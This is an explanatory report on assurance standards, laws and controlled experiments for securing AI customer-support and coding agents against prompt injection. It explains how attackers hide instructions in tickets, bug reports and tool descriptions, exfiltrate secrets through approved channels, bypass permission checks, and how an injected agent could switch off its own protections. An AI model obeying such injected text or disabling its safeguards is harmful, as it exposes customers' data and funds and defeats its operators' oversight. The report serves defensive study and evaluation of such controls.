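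The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results too. If a vendor changed its model the day after a quarterly test, its agent could handle about 180,000 of the shop's tickets before the next one. AIUC told the Board that a company should reassess the affected controls when a model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions change. The shop could require this in its contract with the vendor.

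AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported that the company started with $15 million in funding and a plan to offer insurance, audits and certification for agents. Selling insurance could make the tests stricter, because an insurer loses money when an agent it has approved causes damage. But AIUC also profits when more vendors seek certificates, and a test that many of them fail would be harder to sell. Which incentive is stronger depends partly on how AIUC and other insurers split each loss.

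ISO, the international standards body, publishes standards, audit firms certify companies against them, and national accreditation bodies check the audit firms. Under AIUC-1, however, the company that wrote the standard also runs the technical tests and decides who gets a certificate. The accounting firm Sensiba works under both systems. The US accreditation body ANAB has accredited it to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, and it has provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor.

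AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence". If every vendor passes the same tests, an attack those tests miss could work against every vendor. The shop can reduce this risk by having its own testers attack the agent while it is set up with its real tools and refund limits.

### What KPMG's certificate shows

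In August 2026, KPMG (2026) became the first Big Four accounting firm to obtain an AIUC-1 certificate. It covers aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's professionals by voice and summarises what they know. The agent went through more than 900 technical tests for risks including prompt injection, hallucination (invented facts), unsafe content and conversations about high-risk subjects. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal, told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

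This is better evidence about an agent's behaviour than a clean SOC 2 report that never mentions prompt injection, because somebody attacked the agent. But KPMG's announcement doesn't break down the 900 tests by type. Suppose 300 of them were injection attempts and none succeeded. If real attacks resembled the test attacks, KPMG could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% would work. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who sent 100 injected tickets would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers can change their wording after each failure, so the true risk may be higher.

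The certificate applies only to aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews colleagues. That agent needs protection against revealing what they said, but it doesn't issue refunds to strangers as the shop's agent does. A certificate for a customer-support agent would be more useful to the shop. KPMG lists one such agent, Fin, as certified.

Even a certificate for the product the shop buys wouldn't cover how the shop sets it up. A vendor might pass with a $50 refund limit and two tools, and the shop might then raise the limit to $500 and connect its whole order database. AIUC itself told the Board that a supplier's certificates don't show whether a particular use is properly configured and controlled. Tahirkheli said that certification doesn't remove risk and that the amount of testing should depend on an agent's purpose, authority, access and possible impact. By that measure, the shop's agent needs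 a lot of testing because it can spend money and read customer records.

### The combined offering with the AICPA

On 18 October 2026, the AICPA announced a new offering with AIUC in the news list on its *Audit & Assurance* page. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for agents. The combination makes sense because the two standards cover different failures. A SOC 2 examination can find that a former employee's account still works, and an AIUC-1 test can find that an agent obeys instructions hidden in a ticket.

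The buyer still has to check that both parts cover the same system, including any component, such as a search index, that connects the agent to the rest of the vendor's software.

AICPA and AIUC call their AI assurance certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). How independent the review is depends on AIUC's role. If AIUC runs the technical tests, as it does for its own certificate, the accountant will be relying on tests by a company that also sells insurance. The offering is still in a pilot phase, according to the Journal of Accountancy, so few vendors can have it yet.

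### NIST's work on agents

NIST has set no security requirements specifically for agents. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and most of its work on agent security since then has been plans and requests for comment.

The most detailed plan is in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper that was open for comment until 2 April. It proposes a project to show how companies can identify agents, limit their access, link them to the people they act for, log their actions and track where their data came from. The project would build working examples from commercial products and publish a voluntary practice guide for companies.

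The project would mostly use existing standards. OAuth would handle permissions, and SPIFFE would give each running program an identity that other programs can verify. SCIM automates creating and removing accounts, so it could help remove access that agents still have after a project ends. Next Generation Access Control, an attribute-based system, could apply finer rules than role-based access allows.

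Booth and colleagues leave the hardest problems open, asking readers how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. They also ask which controls prevent prompt injection and which limit the damage afterwards. Their suggested examples are agents that help staff, analyse security data or develop software. Agents that serve the public, such as the shop's, may be left to a later stage.

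NIST's other project builds on SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. US federal agencies must use it, and private companies can choose to. The catalogue covers encryption, access, isolation between processes and audit logs. Its least-privilege rule applies to users and to processes that act for them, a description that fits an agent well.

An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 controls to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. NIST began the project with a concept paper in August 2025 and released an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. As of 20 October, it listed the two agent overlays only as proposals. That day, it changed "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the project's name to comply with an executive order, so buyers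 may need to search for both terms.

Until the overlays exist, a federal agency can apply the general controls to an agent as it would to other software. The agency would give the agent its own account, encrypt its data and log its actions. It would still have to decide for itself how to test for injected instructions.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Controls Matrix

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks, among other things, whether the organisation assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and corrects problems. The standard includes a control on event logging, which should be on at least while a system is in use. It leaves most technical choices, such as whether to use a microVM, to the organisation's risk assessment.

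A vendor can therefore have a well-run process and still release an agent that obeys injected instructions. Zeltser recommends looking for both certificates, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system and AIUC-1 covers the agent. KPMG obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2025, nine months before the certificate for aIQ Capture.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes a more technical list called the AI Controls Matrix. It extends the group's older list for cloud services, which covers encryption, identity, separation of customers and logging. The group's auditing guidelines for application providers, which would include the shop's vendor, cover threats specific to AI. The guidelines call for professional judgment, so two auditors could still reach different conclusions about the same agent, as they can under SOC 2.

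The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* compares the two sets of controls, so a vendor can reuse evidence from one for the other and see what is missing. The Alliance also recommends AIUC-1 for companies in regulated industries and those whose customers want proof of AI governance, though this recommendation isn't fully independent because it helped develop AIUC-1.

### Laws that require some of the five

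The laws below mainly require companies to protect data, and they apply to an agent because it handles that data. None of them requires a SOC 2 report.

New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, 23 NYCRR 500, is the most specific. If an insurer in the state used the same support agent as the shop, it would need to:

- encrypt private data on disks and on external networks, although its security chief can approve an alternative for stored data if encryption isn't feasible
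- limit access to what users need for their jobs, and review it at least once a year
- keep records that can reconstruct important financial transactions for at least five years
- keep the audit trails it needs to detect and respond to serious security incidents for at least three years
- arrange a penetration test every year

The access requirement refers to a "user's job", which suits an employee better than an agent. But the regulation's definition of a privileged account (one with powers such as changing other accounts) explicitly includes service accounts, which programs use. The annual penetration test could also include attacks on the agent, though the regulation doesn't mention prompt injection. Executives must report each year whether the company complied, and the largest companies also need independent audits. Insurers must also set security requirements for their suppliers, so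 the contract with the agent's vendor will probably include some of these duties.

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, dates from 2003 but covers agents because it limits access to health records to "persons or software programs" with the right permissions. It also requires unique user identities and ways to record and examine activity. Encryption is "addressable", which means a hospital can use a reasonable alternative if it documents why encryption isn't appropriate. In January 2025 the US health department proposed making encryption compulsory, with limited exceptions, and requiring companies to divide their networks into segments. A buyer should check which version applies before signing a contract.

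HIPAA covers healthcare providers, health insurers and companies that process health data for them. It wouldn't normally apply to the shop, even if a customer mentions an illness when explaining a late return.

GDPR, the EU's data protection law, would apply to the shop if it sells to people in the EU. Article 32 requires security measures that suit the risk, taking cost and current technology into account. It names encryption as an example of a suitable measure and requires companies to test their measures regularly. It doesn't specifically require roles, sandboxes or audit logs, but a regulator could decide that the shop's security was inadequate if it gave one agent access to 200,000 customer records without a log. A breach of Article 32 can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

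Article 32 of GDPR also requires companies to ensure that any "natural person" with access to personal data follows instructions. An agent isn't a natural person, so this duty doesn't apply to it directly, but the general duty to provide suitable security still applies when a company replaces an employee with software.

The EU AI Act contains the clearest duty to log what an AI system does, but only for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and both the provider and the company using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the shop used an agent to screen applicants, deleting all of its logs after 30 days would break this rule. An agent that only answers questions about orders and issues refunds probably isn't high-risk.

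Article 15 of the Act comes closer to addressing prompt injection than the other three laws do. It requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". That wording originally described attacks such as altered images that fool a classifier, but it also fits a ticket with hidden instructions. The Act doesn't set a minimum score for these measures, and providers assess most high-risk systems themselves.

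The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that deploys a recruitment agent now has more than a year before the logging duty begins, but GDPR already applies.

In the table, "outside check" means an assessment by someone other than the company, such as the SOC 2 report in the buyer's list.

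| Instrument | Binding? | Outside check | Encryption | Access | Isolation | Logs | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Only by contract | Auditor, plus AIUC's tests | Part of securing the model's environment | Limits on tools and data | Separates customers' data | Yes | Tested |
| NIST SP 800-53 | On US federal agencies | For higher-risk systems | Yes | Yes, including for programs | Yes | Yes | Agent overlays only planned |
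| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only by contract | Certification audit | Left to risk assessment | Left to risk assessment | Left to risk assessment | Yes | Left to risk assessment |
| AI Controls Matrix | Only by contract | Optional | Yes | Yes | Separates customers and networks | Yes | Covers threats specific to AI |
| 23 NYCRR 500 | On financial companies licensed in New York | Independent audits for the largest | Yes, with an alternative for stored data | Yes, reviewed yearly | Not named | Three or five years | Not named, but yearly penetration tests |
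| HIPAA Security Rule | On US healthcare and its contractors | Not required | Yes, or a documented alternative | Yes, including for programs | No general duty | Yes | Not named |
| GDPR Article 32 | On companies that handle personal data under EU law | Not required | Where appropriate | Only as part of suitable security | Not named | Only as part of suitable security | Not named, but regular testing |
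| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | For some systems | Not named | Not named | Not named | At least six months | Measures against manipulated inputs |

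## Controlled experiments on permissions and isolation

A law or standard can require access limits and isolation without showing how many attacks they stop. Researchers measure this by attacking the same agent with a control off and then on, and comparing the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. They also count how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, because a control that refused every tool call would stop every attack but also prevent the agent from doing its work.

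### How a rule decides one tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a checker between an agent and its tools. The checker compares each tool call with a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. For the ticket about the faulty mixer, the shop's rules might be:

- allow "look up order" if the customer number is 20817
- allow "refund" if the order is 4502 and the amount is at most $200
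- allow "send email" if the recipient is the address on that customer's account
- forbid "send email" if there is more than one recipient

Suppose the ticket also contains a hidden instruction, and the agent tries to email fifty orders to an outside address. The checker handles that call as follows:

1. It intercepts the call before the email tool receives it.
2. It picks out the rules for "send email" and puts the forbidding rule ahead of the allowing one.
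3. It fills in the call's actual values. There is only one recipient, so the forbidding rule doesn't apply.
4. It tries the allowing rule. The address isn't the customer's, so that rule doesn't apply either.
5. With no rules left, it blocks the call and sends the agent an error message with the reason, so the agent can carry on with the real request.

No language model is involved in these steps, so clever wording in a ticket can't change the decision. But the two $175 refunds for the mixer would both pass, because the conditions check each call separately.

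Writing such rules by hand for every ticket would take too long, so a language model writes them from the user's request. It can also propose changes after a tool returns new information. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call the old ones blocked. If they would, the change needs approval. Changes that only tighten the rules take effect automatically.

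In the experiments, the person who gives the agent its task is honest and the attacker controls only what the tools return. The shop can't assume this, because customers' requests arrive as tickets and an attacker can submit one too. If a model wrote the rules from the ticket's text, an attacker could ask for the permissions they wanted. The shop would have to build the rules from its own records, such as the customer's number, before any model reads the ticket.

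### What the rules stopped

Shi and colleagues tested their rules on two sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers office work, team messaging, banking and travel, with instructions injected into material such as emails and web pages. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten kinds of agent and five attack templates. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the rules. Without the rules, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks and 70.3% of the ASB attacks succeeded. With the rules, only 1.0% of the AgentDojo attacks and 3.9% of the ASB attacks did, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

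Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write the rules by hand, no attacks succeeded.

The results also depended on who approved changes to the rules. With the original rules fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. Approving every change automatically gave the 1.0% result, which was lower partly because many changes tightened the rules. With a human reviewer, no attacks succeeded, but the experiment assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who always refused to add an attacker's address to the list of recipients. A supervisor at the shop would have to recognise that address among many ordinary ones.

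Only 6% of the changes needed approval, so a reviewer would have little to do. The agent does need extra model calls, one to write the initial rules and more during the task to decide whether to change them.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives a more sceptical assessment, because the guarantee depends on correct and complete rules and an injected tool result could lead the update step to loosen them. The solver detects such a change, but this helps only if somebody then rejects it. The rules also don't cover the content of the agent's replies, so an attacker could still make the agent give a customer false information.

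*AC4A* attaches permissions to records instead of tools. Permission to read June 2026 in a calendar applies whether the agent calls the calendar's API or opens its web page. *AC4A* demonstrates this with GPT-5.4-mini on a simple game and a flight booking. An agent with permission to read June could not read July, add an event or see a credit card until the user granted each permission. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves and did not measure attack success rates or delay, so these were demonstrations rather than attack tests.

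The flight example also exposed gaps that would matter to a shop. A limit such as "checkout only under $200" needs its own category of resource, because the permissions can't compare amounts. Permissions also last until someone removes them. If a user lets the agent change one calendar event, the agent can later use the same permission to delete another event on that day.

### Separating instructions from data

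CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses two language models. A planning model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads untrusted text, such as an email, but has no tools. Its answers can fill in values in the program, such as a date or an amount, but can't add steps. If the shop's program is "read the ticket, look up the order, reply to the customer", a hidden instruction can't add a step that emails fifty orders to someone else.

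An injected ticket could still change a value, for example by making the second model report that the customer is owed $200 instead of $40. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from and who may read it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a policy receives this information with each tool call and its arguments, then allows or denies the call. The shop could use such a policy to block any email containing another customer's records.

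In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which a coordinating agent hands work to specialised ones. They adapted AgentDojo to these systems and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting. In the table, "CaMeL on each agent" protects every agent separately, and the setting in the last column also protects the messages between them.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL for messages too |
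|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two of the older models account for nearly all of the improvement in the average. CaMeL could reduce the rate for Claude Fable 5 by only 1.5 percentage points, and it could not improve on GPT-5.5's rate against these attacks, which was already zero. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that zero as immunity, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested.

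In every attack that got past the separately protected agents, one agent read untrusted text and passed it to another as part of an instruction, and the second agent treated the whole message as trustworthy. A shop would have this problem if one agent read tickets and told another what to refund. The improved version sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its software rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

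These tests included no policies on values, so the results show how well CaMeL protects the list of steps, but not whether it would stop an injected ticket from raising a refund from $40 to $200. The program that tracks where values came from can also miss some indirect influences.

CaMeL reduced useful work much more than the rules in *Progent* did. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, such as finding the sensors that could reveal an overheating compressor, protecting each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Protecting the messages as well lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarised the original CaMeL results as "comparable task performance", so the loss seems to depend heavily on the tasks.

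Most of the failures happened because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any data. If the shop's agent looks up an order and finds that the parcel went to the wrong warehouse, it may need to contact that warehouse. An ordinary agent can add the step, but an agent that uses CaMeL can contact the warehouse only if its program already allowed for it. CaMeL would suit a refund with a few predictable outcomes better than an unusual complaint.

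### Restricting the tools

An agent that follows its instructions perfectly can still run a malicious tool. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each MCP tool server a manifest, a short list of the permissions it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves particular folders and web addresses, and a container blocks everything else.

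In one experiment, a server built to steal a private login key ran in three settings. With no restrictions, it read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. With access to the key file blocked as well, it could not read the key.

Bühler and colleagues also tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The container prevented nine attacks, including several that tried to contact an unapproved address. The attacks it couldn't prevent stayed within the server's permissions or didn't touch the computer's resources. In one, a clock tool's description contained an instruction for the agent to redirect payments it made through another, legitimate tool. In another, an attacker could exploit a flaw in how a server queried its own database.

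A container like this could stop the shop's email connector from sending copies of every message to a stranger's server, but not from sending them through the shop's approved email provider.

The container added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds when a server started and less than a millisecond to each operation afterwards. Getting the manifests right takes more effort. Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers and asked the developers of 96 of those servers to check the results. About three quarters didn't reply. Developers accepted 17 manifests and rejected four, and the paper's accuracy figure of 80.9% is based on those 21 manifests.

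The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the automatic ones. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 permissions (96%), but only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Most of the differences were missing permissions, which would stop part of a server from working. Six differences gave a server more access than it needed. A company that uses automatic manifests should expect to correct many of them.

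The evidence for *Sandlock*, the lightweight sandbox for Linux, is narrower. Its developers ran ten checks, such as whether a program could read a forbidden file or connect to an unlisted address, and every result matched the policy. The checks used no language model or set of attacks, so they show that the rules work as written but not how hard they are to bypass.

*Sandlock* adds little overhead, though. It added about 5 milliseconds to a program's start and didn't measurably slow a database. When the sandbox had to inspect each network message, a round trip between two programs on the same machine rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, a delay nobody would notice in a support agent. *Sandlock* still recommends a microVM when customers who might attack each other share a machine. This applies to a vendor that runs customers' code for hundreds of businesses.

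### When the attacker already controls the agent

Some experiments assume that an injection has already worked. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, gives the attacker full control of a coding agent and tests what the surrounding software still prevents. The experiment uses scripted attacks and no language model, so the results don't depend on how easily a particular model is fooled.

The title refers to a common flaw in permission checks. A rule may allow an agent to read a file called "notes", but that name can be a link to a file of passwords. The check approves the name, and the computer then opens the password file. Commey's system finds the actual file before deciding whether to allow access, then confirms it is still the same file when opening it. It applies the same idea to commands, network addresses and human approvals. The agent runs in a sandbox and can reach files, programs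 or the network only through a broker that makes these checks.

Commey ran 74 attacks against five setups. "Held for review" means the system stopped the request and waited for a person, who didn't respond.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Held for review |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 74 | 0 |
| A list of allowed tools and commands | 66 | 0 |
| The same list, plus a sandbox for the commands | 56 | 0 |
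| Commey's broker, without a sandbox for the agent | 12 | 13 |
| The full system | 2 | 14 |

The third setup imitates the sandboxes in commercial coding agents, although Commey didn't test the products themselves. The sandbox restricted only the commands that the agent started, not the agent's own software, and those commands could still read any file on the computer. A supplier can therefore truthfully say that it "uses a sandbox" while leaving most of these attacks possible.

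The broker also needs the sandbox around the agent. Without the sandbox, ten attacks succeeded by bypassing the broker, for example by opening a network connection directly or approving the agent's own request.

The two attacks that got past the full system disguised a secret and sent it to an approved address. Commey's filter searches outgoing messages for text that looks like a key, so it catches careless leaks but not disguised ones.

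Much of the protection came from human review. When Commey turned off the approval step and let every sensitive request run, the number of successful attacks rose from 2 to 20 out of 74. A reviewer who approves everything would probably let about as many succeed.

The full system completed 43 of 46 single operations and asked for approval eight times. But it completed only four of seven longer jobs, because it blocks programs from starting other programs and blocks some common ways of saving work. The setup with an ordinary sandbox completed all seven. The broker took about 4 milliseconds to answer a request, and programs took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer to run, which is short compared with the time a model takes to reply.

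Commey also found eight flaws in the system while writing the attacks and reviewing the code. Seven were mismatches between a name and the thing it referred to, which was the problem the system was meant to solve. In one case, after a person approved a set of changes, the agent could add another file before using the approval. Commey fixed all eight but kept finding new variations when adding attacks, so other flaws probably remain.

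### Encryption and audit trails

None of these experiments measures how much harm encryption or an audit trail prevents. Commey's system keeps a signed log in a hash chain, and writing each entry takes about 0.12 milliseconds. But all 14 versions with parts removed still include the log, so the results don't show whether it made any attack less damaging.

Earlier tests of audit trails, such as the *Hearsay* experiments, measured how many altered records a comparison with an outside copy could find. These results are useful for investigators, but they don't measure how much money an audit trail would save a company. An experiment could measure this by letting an injected agent issue refunds in a simulated shop, with and without an alert based on the log, and comparing the losses by the time a supervisor switches the agent off. The savings would depend mostly on how quickly the supervisor reacts.

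The closest evidence on encryption is the test of Corvic's credential broker, which measured whether the agent could see a key but not whether hiding the key reduced theft. The case for encryption therefore still rests on how encryption works rather than on experiments with agents. That case is strong for a stolen backup, because a thief can't read encrypted data without the key.

### How far the results carry over

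Most of these tests use a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can study a refusal and try something else. Shi and colleagues tested this most thoroughly, using three kinds of adaptive attack, including injected text that told the rule-writing model to permit the attacker's tools. The attack success rate rose only slightly, even with every change approved automatically.

That is encouraging, but the defence's own designers chose the attacks, and several of them had helped to build the automated attack tool. An independent team with more time might find stronger attacks. Commey notes that adaptive attackers still get past defences that rely on training the model or marking untrusted text. The same could happen to any control in which a model makes the decision. An attacker facing a fixed rule has to find something harmful that the rule allows, or a flaw in the software that enforces it.

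The rules themselves are another reason for caution. Commey wrote the attacks and the 26 default rules about files. *AC4A* relies on settings its researchers wrote to link each part of Outlook's calendar to a permission, and acknowledges that these can stop working when the page changes. Someone at the shop would have to write similar rules without knowing which attacks to expect, and then keep them up to date. Shi and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having a model write the rules, but they also allowed all non-sensitive read-only tools. In a shop, a read-only tool could still expose every customer's order.

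Choices about what to count can also affect the results. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade an agent to choose a different but genuine hotel, because their rules aren't designed to stop such attacks. They also corrected the results of another attack by hand, because the benchmark counted blocked calls as successes. Both decisions are reasonable and explained in the paper, but a buyer who sees "1.0%" in a brochure won't know about them.

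Both the benefits and the drawbacks of these controls may be smaller with newer models. Shi and colleagues' main results come from a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024. When they ran the agent on Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without the rules and 0.5% with them. The rules still stopped more than 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but there were far fewer of these. A vendor that advertises the drop from 39.9% may therefore be overstating what its customers will gain. Newer models also lost less useful work under CaMeL, so strict controls may become more practical.

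Benchmark tasks are also simpler than real jobs. Shi and colleagues suggest that the first set of rules worked well because many AgentDojo requests state their goal clearly. Customers are often less clear, and a request like "It's broken again, same as last time" gives a model very little from which to work out the right permissions. Longer work also succeeded less often in Commey's results, where 93% of single operations succeeded but only 57% of complete jobs did. Those jobs all came from one small programming project.

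### How a small success rate adds up

An attack success rate of 2% sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. The formula for an accountant's sample works here too. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. One hundred tickets are 5% of what the shop receives in a day.

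| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 3.9% | 33% | 98% | Over 99% |

The 0.2% row matches the average for CaMeL on each agent, and the 1% and 3.9% rows match Shi and colleagues' results. The 0.4% row applies when none of 949 attacks succeeds. The true rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 0.4%, which would give an attacker with 100 attempts a one in three chance of succeeding at least once.

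Real attempts aren't fully independent. A 1% average might mean that every attack has a 1% chance, or that one attack in a hundred always works and the rest never do. In the second case, sending the same failed ticket again achieves nothing, but an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it as often as they like. The shop could also suspend an account after three refused tool calls, so that the attacker would need a new account for every few attempts. It can also tell from the refusals that someone is trying to attack it.

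The formula also doesn't apply to an action that a correctly enforced rule always forbids. If the support role can't change prices, every request to change them fails. The percentages describe attacks that the rules don't block, so the shop also needs to limit what an attacker gains from each success. At a 2% rate, 100 injected tickets would succeed twice on average. Those two successes would expose at most two customers' records if the agent's credential covered only the ticket's customer, but with the support role alone, either could expose all 200,000.

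## Penetration tests and surveys of agents in use

In a controlled experiment, researchers know which security controls are on because they set them up. A company may not know that its own agent's sandbox has a gap, or that its log leaves out half of what happened, until someone examines the running system. Testers have attacked a few commercial agents, researchers have read the code of many more, and software vendors have surveyed thousands of people about how their companies manage agents.

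### Attacks on two commercial products

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* describes two penetration tests that IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed commercial products. Most earlier research was on open-source agents. Commercial products might have been safer, because they usually face stricter coding standards and security reviews.

The first product helps programmers fix bugs in code stored on GitHub. Somebody reports a bug, a developer tags the report, and one or more agents read it, find the relevant code and propose a fix, which the product can also write for a developer to approve. Anyone who can report a bug can therefore put text in front of the agents. IBM's testers had the source code and a diagram of the infrastructure, and they attacked a copy of the product in an isolated pre-production environment. They say having the code saved time but wasn't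 essential, because a determined attacker could work out similar information from the agents' replies.

The testers influenced the proposed fixes by writing false bug reports. When a report disagreed with the code, the agents often relied on the report. The testers were also able to run arbitrary code on the product's servers. The agents' container did little to stop the testers because it allowed connections to an outside computer and had access to storage holding code from other repositories. When an attack failed, the agents posted detailed feedback that would help an attacker improve the next attempt.

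The second product let customers build chatbots with tools, including one that ran Python code and one for creating custom tools. Its developers treated it as a playground and expected customers to add their own security before putting a chatbot to real use. The model identified one of the testers' requests as potentially unsafe but carried it out anyway. A debugging screen also let the testers run custom tools without involving the model. The container had no limits on outgoing connections and held security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files from one session could remain in a later one, so one customer might have found another's data.

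A newer model might resist the false bug reports better, but it couldn't have fixed the flaw in the second product that let the testers bypass the model.

The paper describes the kinds of weakness without counting them or rating their severity. Both products had serious flaws, which suggests that such flaws were fairly common in 2025. If only one product in ten had them, two products picked at random would both have them just 1% of the time. These two weren't picked at random, however, so the evidence is weaker than that calculation implies.

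### What the developers had relied on

After the tests, the IBM team asked the developers which safeguards they already had. The developers of the bug-fixing assistant counted the tag on a report as approval, and said that a user who added it was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub shows people a formatted version of each report, while the agents read the raw text. The testers could hide instructions in the formatting, so a developer could approve an attack even after reading all the visible text.

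The assistant also had lists of allowed and forbidden commands. Some of the allowed commands had little-known features that could start other programs, and any command that matched the allowed list skipped the check against the forbidden list. A list of allowed tools and commands was similarly weak in Commey's experiments, where it stopped only 8 of 74 attacks.

The developers monitored the agents with cloud infrastructure that already hosted ordinary applications. It didn't flag the malicious activity, because the agents' actions came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address. Such monitoring could still satisfy the SOC 2 criterion on unusual activity.

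The agents' internal steps (their reasoning, the actions they chose and the results they got back) were "not always logged". Ordinary system logs recorded what the agents did to the computers, so an investigator could see that a command had run but not why the agent had run it. Checks that could block an action before it happened were also uncommon, because they would have slowed the agents down. Logging is harder in production than on one developer's laptop, since a single task may pass through several machines and services.

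### Why the testers want more than roles

The paper's four recommended controls follow from these failures. Sandboxing comes first because both products let agents run code with too many privileges and open network access. The testers recommend accounts with few permissions, limits on system calls, a short list of allowed network destinations, and containers without unnecessary tools or secrets.

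The paper calls role-based access insufficient because untrusted text influences an agent's decisions. A role can let the bug-fixing assistant read code repositories, but it can't keep a report about one repository from leading the assistant into another. The paper therefore recommends rules that also consider the user, the repository's owner, the sensitivity of the data and what the task requires. It also recommends operating system restrictions that still apply after an agent has started following an attacker's instructions.

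The third control checks the agent's inputs and outputs. The system would look for hidden instructions in incoming text, compare each tool call with a fixed format and a policy, and remove passwords and keys from replies. Looking for hidden instructions is the least convincing of these checks, because it depends on recognising suspicious patterns, and pattern matching had just failed to block dangerous commands. Checks on tool calls are more reliable because a refund request has only a few fields, while an attacker can word a ticket in any number of ways.

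The last control is logging and monitoring designed for agents, so that developers can see why an agent misbehaved. The paper doesn't report retesting the products with all four controls in place, so its recommendations are expert judgment about what would have helped. The evidence that these controls stop attacks comes mainly from the controlled experiments.

To see whether security had improved since 2025, the IBM team reviewed the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant used through messaging apps. It had many more defences than the two commercial products, including lists of approved users, containers for tools and scans of add-ons. But its main session ran outside the sandbox by default, usually with all the privileges of the person who installed it. The agent could also reach its own program files, so an injected instruction could in theory make it switch off its protections.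 Users could also weaken those protections by accident, because access rules at several levels interacted in complicated ways.

### What the code of 70 projects contains

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) compares the software around the model in 70 publicly available agent projects. Hu found the projects through code searches, earlier papers and links between projects, and fixed the list on 23 March 2026. AI agents helped to find the relevant parts of each project, and human researchers checked the evidence and assigned the categories. For large projects, they read only a sample of the code. A second check of 15 projects agreed with 94% of the original entries.

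| Control | Level | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | None: tools run directly on the host computer | 17% |
| Isolation | Separate process | 45% |
| Isolation | Container | 31% |
| Isolation | WebAssembly | 7% |
| Audit trail | None | 40% |
| Audit trail | Basic text logs | 35% |
| Audit trail | Structured records of who did what and when | 20% |
| Audit trail | Tamper-evident records | 5% |

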